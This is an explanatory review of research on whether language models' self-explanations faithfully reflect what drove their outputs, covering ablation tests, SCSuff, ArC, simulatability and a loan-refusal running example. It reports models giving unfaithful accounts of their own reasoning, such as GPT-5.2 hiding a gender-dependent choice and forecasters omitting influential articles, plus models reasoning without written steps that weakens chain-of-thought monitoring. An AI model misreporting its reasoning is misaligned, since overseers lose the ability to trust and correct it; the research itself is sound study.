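Average scores give a fairer comparison, although they still favour the uncited factors because the researchers picked those by their scores. In the advisor task, the first factor a model cited had an average necessity of 0.731, the second 0.583 and the third 0.482. The highest-scoring uncited factor averaged 0.698. As a group, the three cited factors averaged 0.584, barely more than the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited ones. The models did cite influential facts, but a client who read the three reasons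 as a complete list would miss others that mattered about as much.

When Pawar and colleagues kept one of the three cited facts and hid the other 17 client facts, the model usually recommended a different advisor (average sufficiency 0.264). The ERASER test would keep all three cited facts together. The study did not do this, so its results don't show whether the full list was enough to reproduce the recommendation, as a client would probably assume.

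For prompts, the models cited jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the scores more. The models may have cited jailbreaks more often because they sound more serious. A reviewer who counted citations would therefore be wrong about which risks affect the scores most.

These errors occurred even though the prompt described the tests, telling each model to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome. The prompt also supplied a fixed list of names for the factors. When models could use their own words, running the same input again changed the wording of 93% of the cited reasons in the advisor task, compared with 24% with the fixed list.

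GPT-5.4 got better at choosing which reasons to cite when it reasoned more. With reasoning turned off, 76% of its advisor responses left out a factor with higher sufficiency than the weakest cited one. That share fell to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On prompts, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the cited reasons improved less steadily. In the advisor task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 without reasoning to 0.452 at medium effort, then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

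### How the size of the change affects the score

A necessity score also depends on what the tester puts in place of the original fact. The bank could change "two late payments" to "none", to "one" or to "unknown", and the model might respond differently to each.

Pawar and colleagues compared ways of altering a cited fact, using Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they replaced the first-cited client fact with the most different valid value, the recommended advisor changed 61.5% of the time. When they marked the fact as unknown, it changed 53.1% of the time. The rates were lower for the second and third reasons under both methods, so the order was the same. In a separate sample, the most different value changed the advisor 57.3% of the time, compared with 41.2% for a similar value, such as the next age bracket.

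For prompts, the similar replacement was another passage with the same kind of risk. This replacement still changed the risk score about 31% of the time, whether the original passage belonged to the first, second or third reason cited. Replacing the first-cited passage with one that had a different kind of risk changed the score 70.6% of the time. The wording of a passage may therefore account for a good part of its measured necessity, especially since even a one-point change on the five-point scale counted. Reporting only the 70.6% would probably overstate how much the kind of risk mattered.

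### Removing steps, sources and whole inputs

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied ablation to medical reasoning. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered 100 exam questions with step-by-step explanations. The researchers then redacted one reasoning step at a time from the question and ran the model again. Redacting a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

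The researchers also found that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and took this as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful. But the models had made few mistakes to correct. ChatGPT showed the largest difference, 28 percentage points, but its correction rate comes from only eight questions, and the differences for the other two models could be due to chance. Accuracy across all the altered questions fell by one to five percentage points for every model, so the removals made more answers wrong than they corrected.

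A researcher can also remove each source of evidence, whether or not the model cited it, and check whether the reasoning changes along with the output. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a small model trained to forecast events from news articles. They deleted one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts. For each pair, they measured how much the forecast and the text of the reasoning changed, beyond the usual variation between runs.

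The change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.215. In 460 pairs, the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between ordinary runs. A user reading the reasoning in those cases would have had little chance of learning that the article mattered. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers averaged only three forecasts per prompt, so chance may have produced some of the five-point shifts. They also measured changes in the reasoning by overlap in words and characters, which could miss a short but important change.

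Vision-language models, which take both text and images, allow a coarser test. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten such models to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, and to predict what they would have answered from either one alone. They then gave the models only the summary or only the poster. Another task used a mathematical function's formula and its graph, which contain the same information.

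| Which input alone gives the same answer | Films: models' claims | Films: test results | Functions: models' claims | Functions: test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 48.8% | 25.5% | 5.5% | 17.9% |
| Only the image | 8.3% | 16.9% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Neither | 14.3% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For 38% of the film answers, neither the summary nor the poster was enough, but the models acknowledged this for only 14%. Javadov and colleagues looked more closely at two small Gemma 4 models and found that they wrongly said an input was enough in about 25% of their claims, but wrongly said it wasn't in only 6% to 8%. The models also wrongly treated one input as enough when the other was missing from the start. Restoring the missing summary or poster typically changed 70% of the film answers, while the models expected a change in fewer than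 10%.

The film results exaggerate how often the missing input mattered, because adding or dropping one genre counted as a different answer. When the researchers allowed small differences in a check on the eight open models, the typical rate of change fell from 72% to 63%. Some of the remaining changes may come from the models' sensitivity to any difference in the prompt. Just asking these eight models for the self-report typically changed about 60% of the answers they gave from a single input.

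### Redundant reasons and joint reasons

In the function task, the reasons were often redundant. In 80.9% of cases, either the formula or the graph alone was enough to reproduce the answer, so removing only one would not change it. Testing each input this way would make neither appear to matter, although the model presumably needed at least one. In the 38% of film cases where neither input was enough alone, removing either one changed the answer, so both appear necessary.

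The same thing can happen with the three loan reasons. In the table below, the model's decision depends only on the late payments, the debt and the new job, but the scores for each reason vary with the rule the model follows.

| The model's rule | Decision with one reason removed | Decision with only one reason kept | Necessity of each reason | Sufficiency of each reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if any of the three is present | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 1 |
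| Refuse if at least two are present | Refuse | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only if all three are present | Approve | Approve | 1 | 0 |

Under the "at least two" rule, every reason scores 0 on both measures. A tester might conclude that none of the three played any part in the decision, although together they fully determine it.

Testing the reasons as a group avoids this mistake. Under all three rules, the model refuses when it has the three facts and approves when it has none of them. But a group test cannot detect irrelevant reasons. If the model added the colour of the applicant's car to its list, the group would still pass. To learn which combinations matter, a tester would have to try them separately. Three reasons have only eight combinations, but the 18 facts in a client profile have 262,144, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

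Facts in real records also overlap. If a client's investible assets are removed, a model can guess them from the client's net worth, and a doctor's notes often contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis. This overlap could explain part of the low rate in the medical study. A patient's fever might score 0 because the notes also report chills, even if the model would have used either one.

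### Inputs the model would not normally receive

Deleting information can create an input unlike those the model usually handles. An application that shows only the late payments looks incomplete, and a model might refuse it for that reason alone. The late payments would then get a high sufficiency score even though they did not cause the refusal. For a similar reason, Pawar and colleagues avoided blanks in their main necessity test on client profiles, but their sufficiency test still marked 17 of the 18 client facts as unknown.

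Keeping only the cited words of an ordinary text often leaves an ungrammatical fragment. Kamp and colleagues tried deleting the other words and replacing them with placeholders, and got similar scores. This suggests the choice matters little for the small models they tested, but both methods leave the model with fragments.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that when removing a step from a reasoning trace changes a model's answer, the model may have used that step, or it may be responding unpredictably to a disjointed trace it would never have written. They regard telling these two explanations apart as an unsolved problem.

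Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, try to keep the altered trace natural. Their program replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, rewritten in the same style, and the model then continues from there. The step's score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

score = log p(answer | question, original trace) − log p(answer | question, altered trace)

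A score of 2 means the original answer became e², or about 7.4, times less probable. When the researchers inspected altered traces, they found that the model had usually ignored or corrected the false step if the score was below 0.5, and that the text was usually incoherent if the score was above 8. The highest scores are therefore weak evidence of how much the model had relied on the step.

### Reasoning the model does not write down

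A reason can be removed from a model's explanation only if the model stated it. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found that the model uses one route to calculate the sum and another to look up an approximate answer. When they asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, but did not mention the lookup. Removing the carrying step from that explanation would not reveal the lookup.

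Models can also have more than one way to reach the same answer. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted. The model may have memorised the root or be able to recalculate it, so the step could still have contributed to the original answer.

Some models largely settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer immediately, and on 67% of the main test questions its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal activations of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on its answer. The estimate often did not match the point where the answer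 appeared in the written trace, and the models wrote 58% of the mismatched steps after their answer had stabilised. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, similarly found that models that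 were better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing. Deleting a written step will probably reveal less as models become able to solve harder problems without that step.

Measurements inside a model can sometimes detect an influence that its text omits. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the model's activations whether a forecast was correct. In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning did not, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. But the probe does not show why the forecast changed. The researchers knew which article had caused the change only because they had removed that article.

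Training can also make the written steps matter more. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on altered traces, teaching them to let a changed step affect what followed. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the average step score for one of them, Mistral-7B, rose from 0.07 to 0.72. The researchers report no significant change in accuracy for any model, but Mistral-7B scored 41% on one mathematics test, compared with 50% for a version trained only on final answers. As with E-Closure, making the steps matter more also makes mistakes in them matter more.

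### Influential reasons that are bad reasons

A reason can pass all of these tests without supporting the conclusion. If a model refuses a loan to every applicant from one postcode and approves everyone else, the postcode scores 1 for both necessity and sufficiency, even if borrowers from there always repay.

Researchers who use these tests generally accept this limit. Javadov and colleagues count a model's claim about its inputs as faithful if it matches what the model does, even when the model's answer is wrong. Pawar and colleagues did not assess whether the recommended advisors suited the clients.

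Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write one deliberately misleading news article for each of 489 forecasting questions and added it to the real articles. In 81.2% of cases, the forecasting model changed its forecast and cited the fabricated article. It concealed the article's influence in only 2.5% of cases, and in another 14.7% it mentioned the article but resisted it. When the article changed the forecast, removing it would have shown that the forecast depended on it, but a reader would still have had to check whether the events in the article had happened.

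## Testing whole explanations written in free text

If the model's stated reason is two late payments, a bank can easily delete them from the application. If the model instead writes that the applicant's finances "look stretched", no single entry on the form matches that reason. The model may have inferred it from the debt, the income and perhaps the late payments. One tester might blank out the debt and another all three facts, and they could get different necessity scores for the same sentence.

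Pawar and colleagues used their fixed list of factor names partly to avoid this problem. Some reasons match no particular part of the input. In one text that Mothilal and colleagues used to test explanations of offensive language, the writer calls the idea that science is a male endeavor "scientifically sound". A model might explain that the text demeans women, but no single word in it does, and deleting "male" leaves a sentence that hardly means anything.

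A tester could also replace the input with the model's own explanation, but explanations often state the verdict, which the model would then only have to repeat. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) concluded that there was no reason to trust free-form explanations, because the available consistency checks could not evaluate them.

Researchers have found partial solutions to the problem. One is to add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and see whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) instead compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) objects that this comparison never assesses what the explanation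 says. It also seeks a test that, unlike the hint test, doesn't depend on biases chosen in advance. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hint test also stops finding failures as models improve and no longer follow the hints.

### Other inputs that fit the same explanation

When a model cites fields on a form, the keep-only test asks what the model does with other inputs that have the same values in those fields. Nguyen and colleagues extend this to prose by asking what the model does with other inputs that could have the same explanation. An explanation e is sufficient for an input x if

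p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e) dx′

The left-hand side is the probability that the model gives output y for the original input. The right-hand side is the average probability of y over other inputs x′, weighted by how likely each one is given the explanation. Suppose the model refuses the original loan application with probability 0.90. If it also refuses about 90% of the applications that fit its explanation, the explanation predicts the decision as well as the full application does. If it refuses only 55% of them, the explanation omits something that affected the decision.

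DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes an earlier test by Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) that looks for existing cases with matching explanations and checks whether their outputs also match. This test works for short, standardised explanations, but two free-text explanations rarely match, so someone has to decide which inputs would fit a given explanation.

That decision can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output is not constant given an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. (A distribution here means which inputs occur and how often.)

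For example, a model might refuse every applicant with two late payments, high debt and a new job, unless the applicant has large savings. It explains a refusal by citing those three facts. At one bank, no applicant with those three facts has large savings, so the model refuses them all and the explanation is sufficient. At another bank, 40% of such applicants have large savings, so the model refuses only 60% of them. The same explanation is insufficient there because it doesn't mention that the refused applicant lacked large savings. If the model refused everyone with those three facts, whatever their savings, the explanation would be sufficient at both banks.

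Tests that delete fields also choose a distribution, though testers seldom describe it that way: applications with almost every field marked "unknown".

Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply the distribution. Their metric, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), works as follows:

1. The model answers the original input, which gives a distribution over possible outputs.
2. The model explains its output.
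3. Given the explanation and a prompt asking for alternatives, the model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
4. The model answers each of these inputs with the original task prompt.
5. The metric compares the new outputs with the original ones, using information theory to measure the difference between the two distributions.

Comparing distributions also helps because a model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same prompt twice, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

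The test is lenient because it only requires the model to be consistent with its own interpretation of which inputs its explanation describes. Nguyen and colleagues still found that explanations were generally insufficient. Where targeted tests such as the hint test were possible, their results agreed with SCSuff's. SCSuff scores were only weakly correlated with a model's size, its accuracy or the entropy of its outputs (how widely they are spread). An abstract under another title, *Sufficiency is Relative*, describes the scores as "uncorrelated" with size and accuracy. In either case, using a larger or more accurate model does not reliably produce more complete explanations.

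Larger models do perform better on a related task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their predictions by making small edits to the input that were supposed to change them. The edits' success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. An edit that changes a model's prediction can still leave out much of what the prediction depended on.

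Nguyen and colleagues used the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, to predict which explanations would get the highest and lowest SCSuff scores. A developer could perhaps use such a predictor to flag explanations for closer checking without running the whole test.

However, a high score could have several causes. A model might generate only a narrow range of applicants, none of them with large savings, and so never test the exception. An explanation that copied out the whole application would also score well, because only near-identical applications would fit it, but the reader would not learn which facts mattered. A model that refused everyone would get a perfect score on SCSuff, as it would on the keep-only test.

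### Asking a model to defend its own reasons

Mothilal and colleagues' method, Argument-based Consistency (ArC), varies the question and keeps the input the same. They first ask a model whether a text is toxic and tell it to give reasons that are "non-redundant and jointly sufficient" for its decision. Then, in a fresh conversation each time, they show the model the text again with some or all of its reasons and ask whether any additional reason is required. The model sees its full list of reasons, a single reason if its verdict was "toxic", or the list with one reason left out if its verdict was "not toxic". It should reply that something is missing only in the last case.

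The researchers score the replies about single reasons and shortened lists with these formulas:

reason sufficiency = w × C × (1 − I)

reason necessity = w × C × N

C is the model's confidence in its reply, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words, with more weight on the words that matter most to the meaning. For sufficiency, w is 1 if the model replies that the reason is enough, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0.1 if it replies that the reason is not enough. I measures how confident the model is in any extra reasons it gives and how novel those reasons are. For necessity, w is high when the model replies that something is missing, and N measures how confident the model is in the new reasons and how closely they resemble the one the researchers left out.

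Suppose a model says with 0.8 confidence that a single insult is enough. It scores 0.8 if it stops there, but 0.4 if it adds further reasons with an I of 0.5. If it says with the same confidence that the insult is not enough and adds the same reasons, it scores 0.04.

Mothilal and colleagues ran the test on 1,024 texts from each of five collections. The table gives simple averages over the five.

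| Model | Replied that one reason was enough ("toxic") | Reason sufficiency | Replied that something was missing ("not toxic") | Reason necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 0.04 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 0.36 | 22% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.05 |
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 0.04 | 63% | 0.30 |

The low scores have different causes. Llama 3B and Ministral often ignored the question and repeated that the text was toxic. On single reasons, more than half of their replies were irrelevant in this way. Ministral has the highest necessity score, but it tended to ask for more reasons whatever its verdict, so the score does not show that it understood which reasons a "not toxic" verdict needs.

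When Llama 70B was shown its full list of reasons and asked whether the text supplied any other required reason, it almost always answered, and it said "no" about 95% of the time, compared with about 53% for Llama 8B. Llama 8B did much better on single reasons, but it usually added new ones, which lowered its score. Mothilal and colleagues treat these additions as a contradiction, but the model may also be following the prompt, which tells it to provide any additional reasons it has identified.

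The prompts also reveal the verdict by calling each text "toxic" or "non-toxic" before asking about the reasons, and they include the text itself. A model can therefore accept a weak reason as enough because the text itself is offensive.

Whether Llama 70B's 20% is a bad result depends on the premise that one toxic element is always enough to make a text toxic. Mothilal and colleagues defend this premise as a precaution, because a text that was plainly abusive in one way could escape a "toxic" verdict if the verdict required several elements. This argument works well for cases of serious abuse, but models also give weaker reasons, such as a dismissive tone, which may support a verdict without being enough to justify it. Some of the test texts had toxicity ratings of only 0.5 to 0.6 out of 1. A model that replies "one reason is not enough" for such borderline texts may be right, but ArC would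 penalise it.

The same rule would be wrong for the loan, because a careful officer would say that a new job alone does not justify refusal. Mothilal and colleagues do not propose the rule for other subjects, so anyone who adapts ArC needs to decide first whether the reasons in their field are meant to justify a conclusion separately or together.

Nobody has yet shown that explanations with high ArC scores are better. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human labels or comparable metrics to check the scores against. They checked that the formulas respond as intended. For instance, when they replaced a quarter of the new reasons with reasons about a different text, necessity scores fell by 19%. But they ran these checks on only one model and one collection, and the checks can't show whether a careful reader would agree with the scores. A useful next test would be to give models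 lists of reasons that people had judged inadequate and check whether they respond that more reasons are needed.

### Shortening an explanation until it fails

The length of an explanation gives another way to test it. If someone can cut most of the words and a reader can still work out the answer, the reader did not need those words. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, base their test on a formula for compressing information:

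maximise I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z)

X is the question, Z is the explanation, Y is the correct answer, and I(·;·) is the amount of information that one variable gives about another. A good explanation keeps the information that identifies the answer and drops the rest of the question, and β sets how heavily to penalise any extra information it keeps. Nobody can calculate these quantities directly for a commercial model, so Zahedzadeh and Bahrak replace them with the probability that another model assigns to the correct answer and the reduction in length.

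Seven models answered 2,590 multiple-choice science questions and explained their answers. They then rewrote each explanation at nine lengths, from 10% to 90% shorter. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, received the question, the four options and one version of the explanation, and gave a probability to each option. The researchers repeated the test in Persian. The ranges below cover the seven models that wrote the explanations.

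| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| English: accuracy | 71.2% | 85.0–90.7% |
| English: probability of the correct answer | 80.7% | 81.8–87.3% |
| Persian: accuracy | 47.9% | 69.2–82.6% |
| Persian: probability of the correct answer | 72.8% | 66.1–79.2% |

Accuracy fell as the explanations got shorter, but only slightly for some models. With English explanations 90% shorter than the originals, it stayed above 84% for DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. It fell below 75% for Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1, so their shortest explanations added little to the 71% that the small model reached without an explanation. Accuracy dropped faster in Persian.

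The probabilities are harder to interpret. For two of the seven models, the Persian explanations appear to have made the correct answer less probable than no explanation did. However, the no-explanation figure of 72.8% may be wrong. If the small model picks the option with the highest probability, the correct option can have a probability of at most 50% whenever the model is wrong. With an accuracy of 47.9%, the average probability of the correct answer could therefore be at most about 74%. To reach 72.8%, the model would have to give the correct option a probability of nearly 100% whenever it was right and nearly 50% whenever it was wrong, which is unlikely.

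This test also differs from SCSuff in what it measures, because it scores each explanation against the correct answer even when the model that wrote it chose another one. An explanation that fully and accurately explained a mistake would get a low score. The small model is also given the question and already has some knowledge of science, so a short explanation may pass because the model can fill in the rest. The length at which an explanation fails therefore depends on the reader. For example, a bank's credit officer might need only "late payments, high debt, new job", while the applicant would need several paragraphs.

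### Explanations that give away the answer

The shortest explanation that lets a reader recover the model's answer is the answer itself. For example, "Refuse, because this applicant should not get the loan" gives no reasons, but any reader could tell what the model decided. Researchers call this *answer leakage*, and it can affect any test of whether a reader can recover the answer from the explanation.

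Zahedzadeh and Bahrak try to stop explanations from giving away the answer by replacing option letters and exact copies of an option's text with a placeholder. Paraphrases remain, so if the correct option is "Jupiter", an explanation can still mention "the largest planet in the solar system". Masking can also remove content that the explanation needs. If the correct option is "friction", it is hard to explain why a sliding box slows down without using the word.

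Leakage could affect SCSuff less directly. If a model explains a refusal by calling the applicant "an obviously bad risk", it will probably invent applicants who are obviously bad risks when it writes the alternative applications, and then refuse them too. The outputs would match even though the explanation left out what made the first applicant a bad risk.

In an older test, researchers insert a word into a text and, if the model's answer changes, check whether its explanation mentions the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out that a model can similarly pass this test by repeating the whole text. They instead measure the correlation between whether an inserted word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

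Suppose that 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer. An explanation that mentions all 100 scores zero because it does not distinguish the influential words from the rest. An explanation that mentions 8 of the 10 influential words and 9 of the other 90 has a correlation of 0.56. When Siegel and colleagues applied the test to 62 models, larger models scored higher. Longer explanations mentioned more of the influential words but also more of the others, so a model can look more or less faithful just by changing how much it writes.

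Another solution is to tell the reader the answer, so that the explanation's score can reflect only what it adds beyond that answer.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

Mayne and colleagues use this approach and reach a more favourable conclusion about explanations. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, an observer who learns that a model refused a loan because of late payments can better predict its decision on a similar applicant who always paid on time.

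They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them drawn from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. An observer saw the first case, the model's answer to it and the second case, and predicted the model's answer to the second. The observer then predicted again with the model's explanation of its first answer. Five other language models acted as observers, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. The score is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

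NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed a third of the errors, and the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. An explanation that only repeats the model's answer does not raise the NSG, because observers are given that answer with or without the explanation.

Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave NSGs of 11% to 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users, and when they changed the prompts or the observers. The very small models had the lowest NSGs. NSGs rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones.

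Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that an outsider could not work out from the inputs and outputs. They add that a model may have acquired this information in training, without inspecting its own reasoning at the time.

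These results are compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that explanations are generally insufficient, because an explanation can be useful and still leave out a lot. NSG rises with any improvement over knowing the answer alone, while SCSuff measures whether the explanation fully accounts for the output. In the example with an NSG of 0.33, observers who have read the explanation still predict wrongly in one case out of five. Even the best explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested left almost two-thirds of the observers' errors uncorrected.

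The two tests also use different inputs. Mayne and colleagues use nearby cases, mostly from real records, while SCSuff uses cases the model generates. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem implies that an explanation could be sufficient for one set but not the other. A bank that wants to know how its model would treat its next thousand applicants would learn more from its own records than from generated applications.

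The favourable result is also an average. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation (7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5). In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The explanation never mentioned gender, and anyone who believed it would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose to continue straight again.

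Most of the misleading explanations in the study do not look like concealed bias, as that one does. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts most relevant to the task. For the loan, this would make an explanation least dependable about what matters most to a lender, such as how the model weighs debt against income.

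Mayne and colleagues suggest training models directly to give explanations that predict their behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains for a similar kind of consistency. It asks a model how it handles a type of request, such as one that involves discrimination, and separately gives it a request of that type. The two outputs are consistent if the description predicts what the model does. A model could become more consistent by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. If a lending model uses postcodes but describes itself as ignoring them, the first change would correct the description, and the second would make the model ignore postcodes.

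## Why tests of the same explanation disagree

Suppose a loan application shows a low income, high debt, a new job, and two recent late payments after ten years of punctual ones. A model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90. Explanation A cites the late payments, and explanation B cites the debt and the new job. The bank tests each explanation twice, first by keeping only the facts it cites, then by removing only those facts from the full application.

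| | Only the cited facts | Without the cited facts | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: late payments** | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **B: high debt and new job** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A scores better on ERASER's sufficiency measure, and B scores better on its comprehensiveness measure. A's result means that the late payments alone would produce almost the same output, but clearing them would hardly help the applicant. B's result means that the refusal depends heavily on the debt and the job, although with only those two facts the model's output would not clearly favor approval or refusal.

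A's good sufficiency score is less reassuring because the keep-only test also removed evidence against refusal. When the bank removes B's facts, the late payments remain, but the probability of refusal falls to 0.20. Something else in the application must therefore count against refusal, presumably the ten years of punctual payments.

### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues write eight such tests in one general form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

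faithfulness of e = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with each comparison ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation. To design a test, a researcher has to choose a distribution ν of altered inputs to compare with the original, a function ℓ that scores how favourable the model's response to each one is, and a rule 𝒜 for combining the scores.

*Infidelity* tests explanations that give each fact a number for its influence. The numbers predict how far the model's score will move when the facts change, and infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions. Suppose an explanation assigns 0.30 to the late payments, 0.50 to the debt and 0.20 to the job. It predicts that deleting the late payments will lower the probability of refusal by 0.30, but the actual drop is 0.10, so the squared error is 0.04. It correctly predicts a drop of 0.70 from deleting the debt and the job together. If the tester makes these two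 deletions equally often, the infidelity is 0.02.

| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | One input with only the cited reasons | The answer keeps its probability | None needed for a single comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | One input without the cited reasons | The answer loses probability | None needed for a single comparison |
| Infidelity | Many altered inputs from a chosen distribution | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average of the squared errors |

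Changing any one of these choices can change the result. One test in the collection, the prediction gap on important features, counts a change in either direction as favourable. Altering the ten years of punctual payments would raise the probability of refusal, so an explanation that cited them could do well on this test. It would do badly on comprehensiveness, which counts only a fall in that probability as favourable. The method of aggregation also matters. Doubling all the numbers in an exactly correct explanation would worsen its infidelity score but leave its score on a correlation-based test unchanged.

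Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each disagree with the other two. They use an invented model, one input with four features, and three explanations that each give every feature a number. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest numbers. The table shows the model's output rescaled to a probability, which is 1 for the full input.

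| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first has a perfect infidelity score because its numbers match the effect of deleting each feature separately, but its top two features alone give the answer a probability of only 0.05. No feature in this model counts against the answer, so unlike the loan example, these reversals do not depend on hidden counter-evidence. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with real models and explanations.

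### An incomplete definition or a faulty measurement

The tests may disagree because of measurement error, meaning that they all measure the same quantity but some measure it badly. If so, researchers would need to find out which tests are reliable, for instance by checking how often each scores a faithful explanation higher than a random one. Shanklin and colleagues quote a study of such metrics that found some "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

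Their own view is that faithfulness is incompletely specified, because a bare list of reasons can stand for more than one claim about the model. Explanation A is nearly right if it means that the late payments are enough to produce a refusal, but mostly wrong if it means that the refusal depends on them. Better measurement would not remove this disagreement, because the reversal in the loan example remains even if all the probabilities are exact. Averaging the two scores would not help either, because the average would not measure how well either claim holds.

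Shanklin and colleagues also consider whether the tests disagree because people have rival ideas of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. One person might require the model's internal computation to use the stated reasons, while another requires only that removing those reasons changes the output. The researchers doubt this explains the disagreement, because all eight tests judge an explanation by the model's outputs on different inputs. However, the tests have this in common partly because the researchers' framework admits only tests that work this way. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about internal computation could still reasonably reject all eight.

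Incomplete specification and measurement error, such as noise from too few runs, can also occur together. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as how to replace a removed fact, could count as either. The bank could repeat both tests with more runs and more realistic replacements. If the rankings still conflict, it probably has to decide which claim it needs from the explanation.

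### What US lenders must disclose

US law partly settles which reasons a lender must give when it refuses credit. Under the CFPB regulation *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the stated reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB commentary requires the reasons to be accurate and forbids a lender that uses a scoring system from leaving out a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

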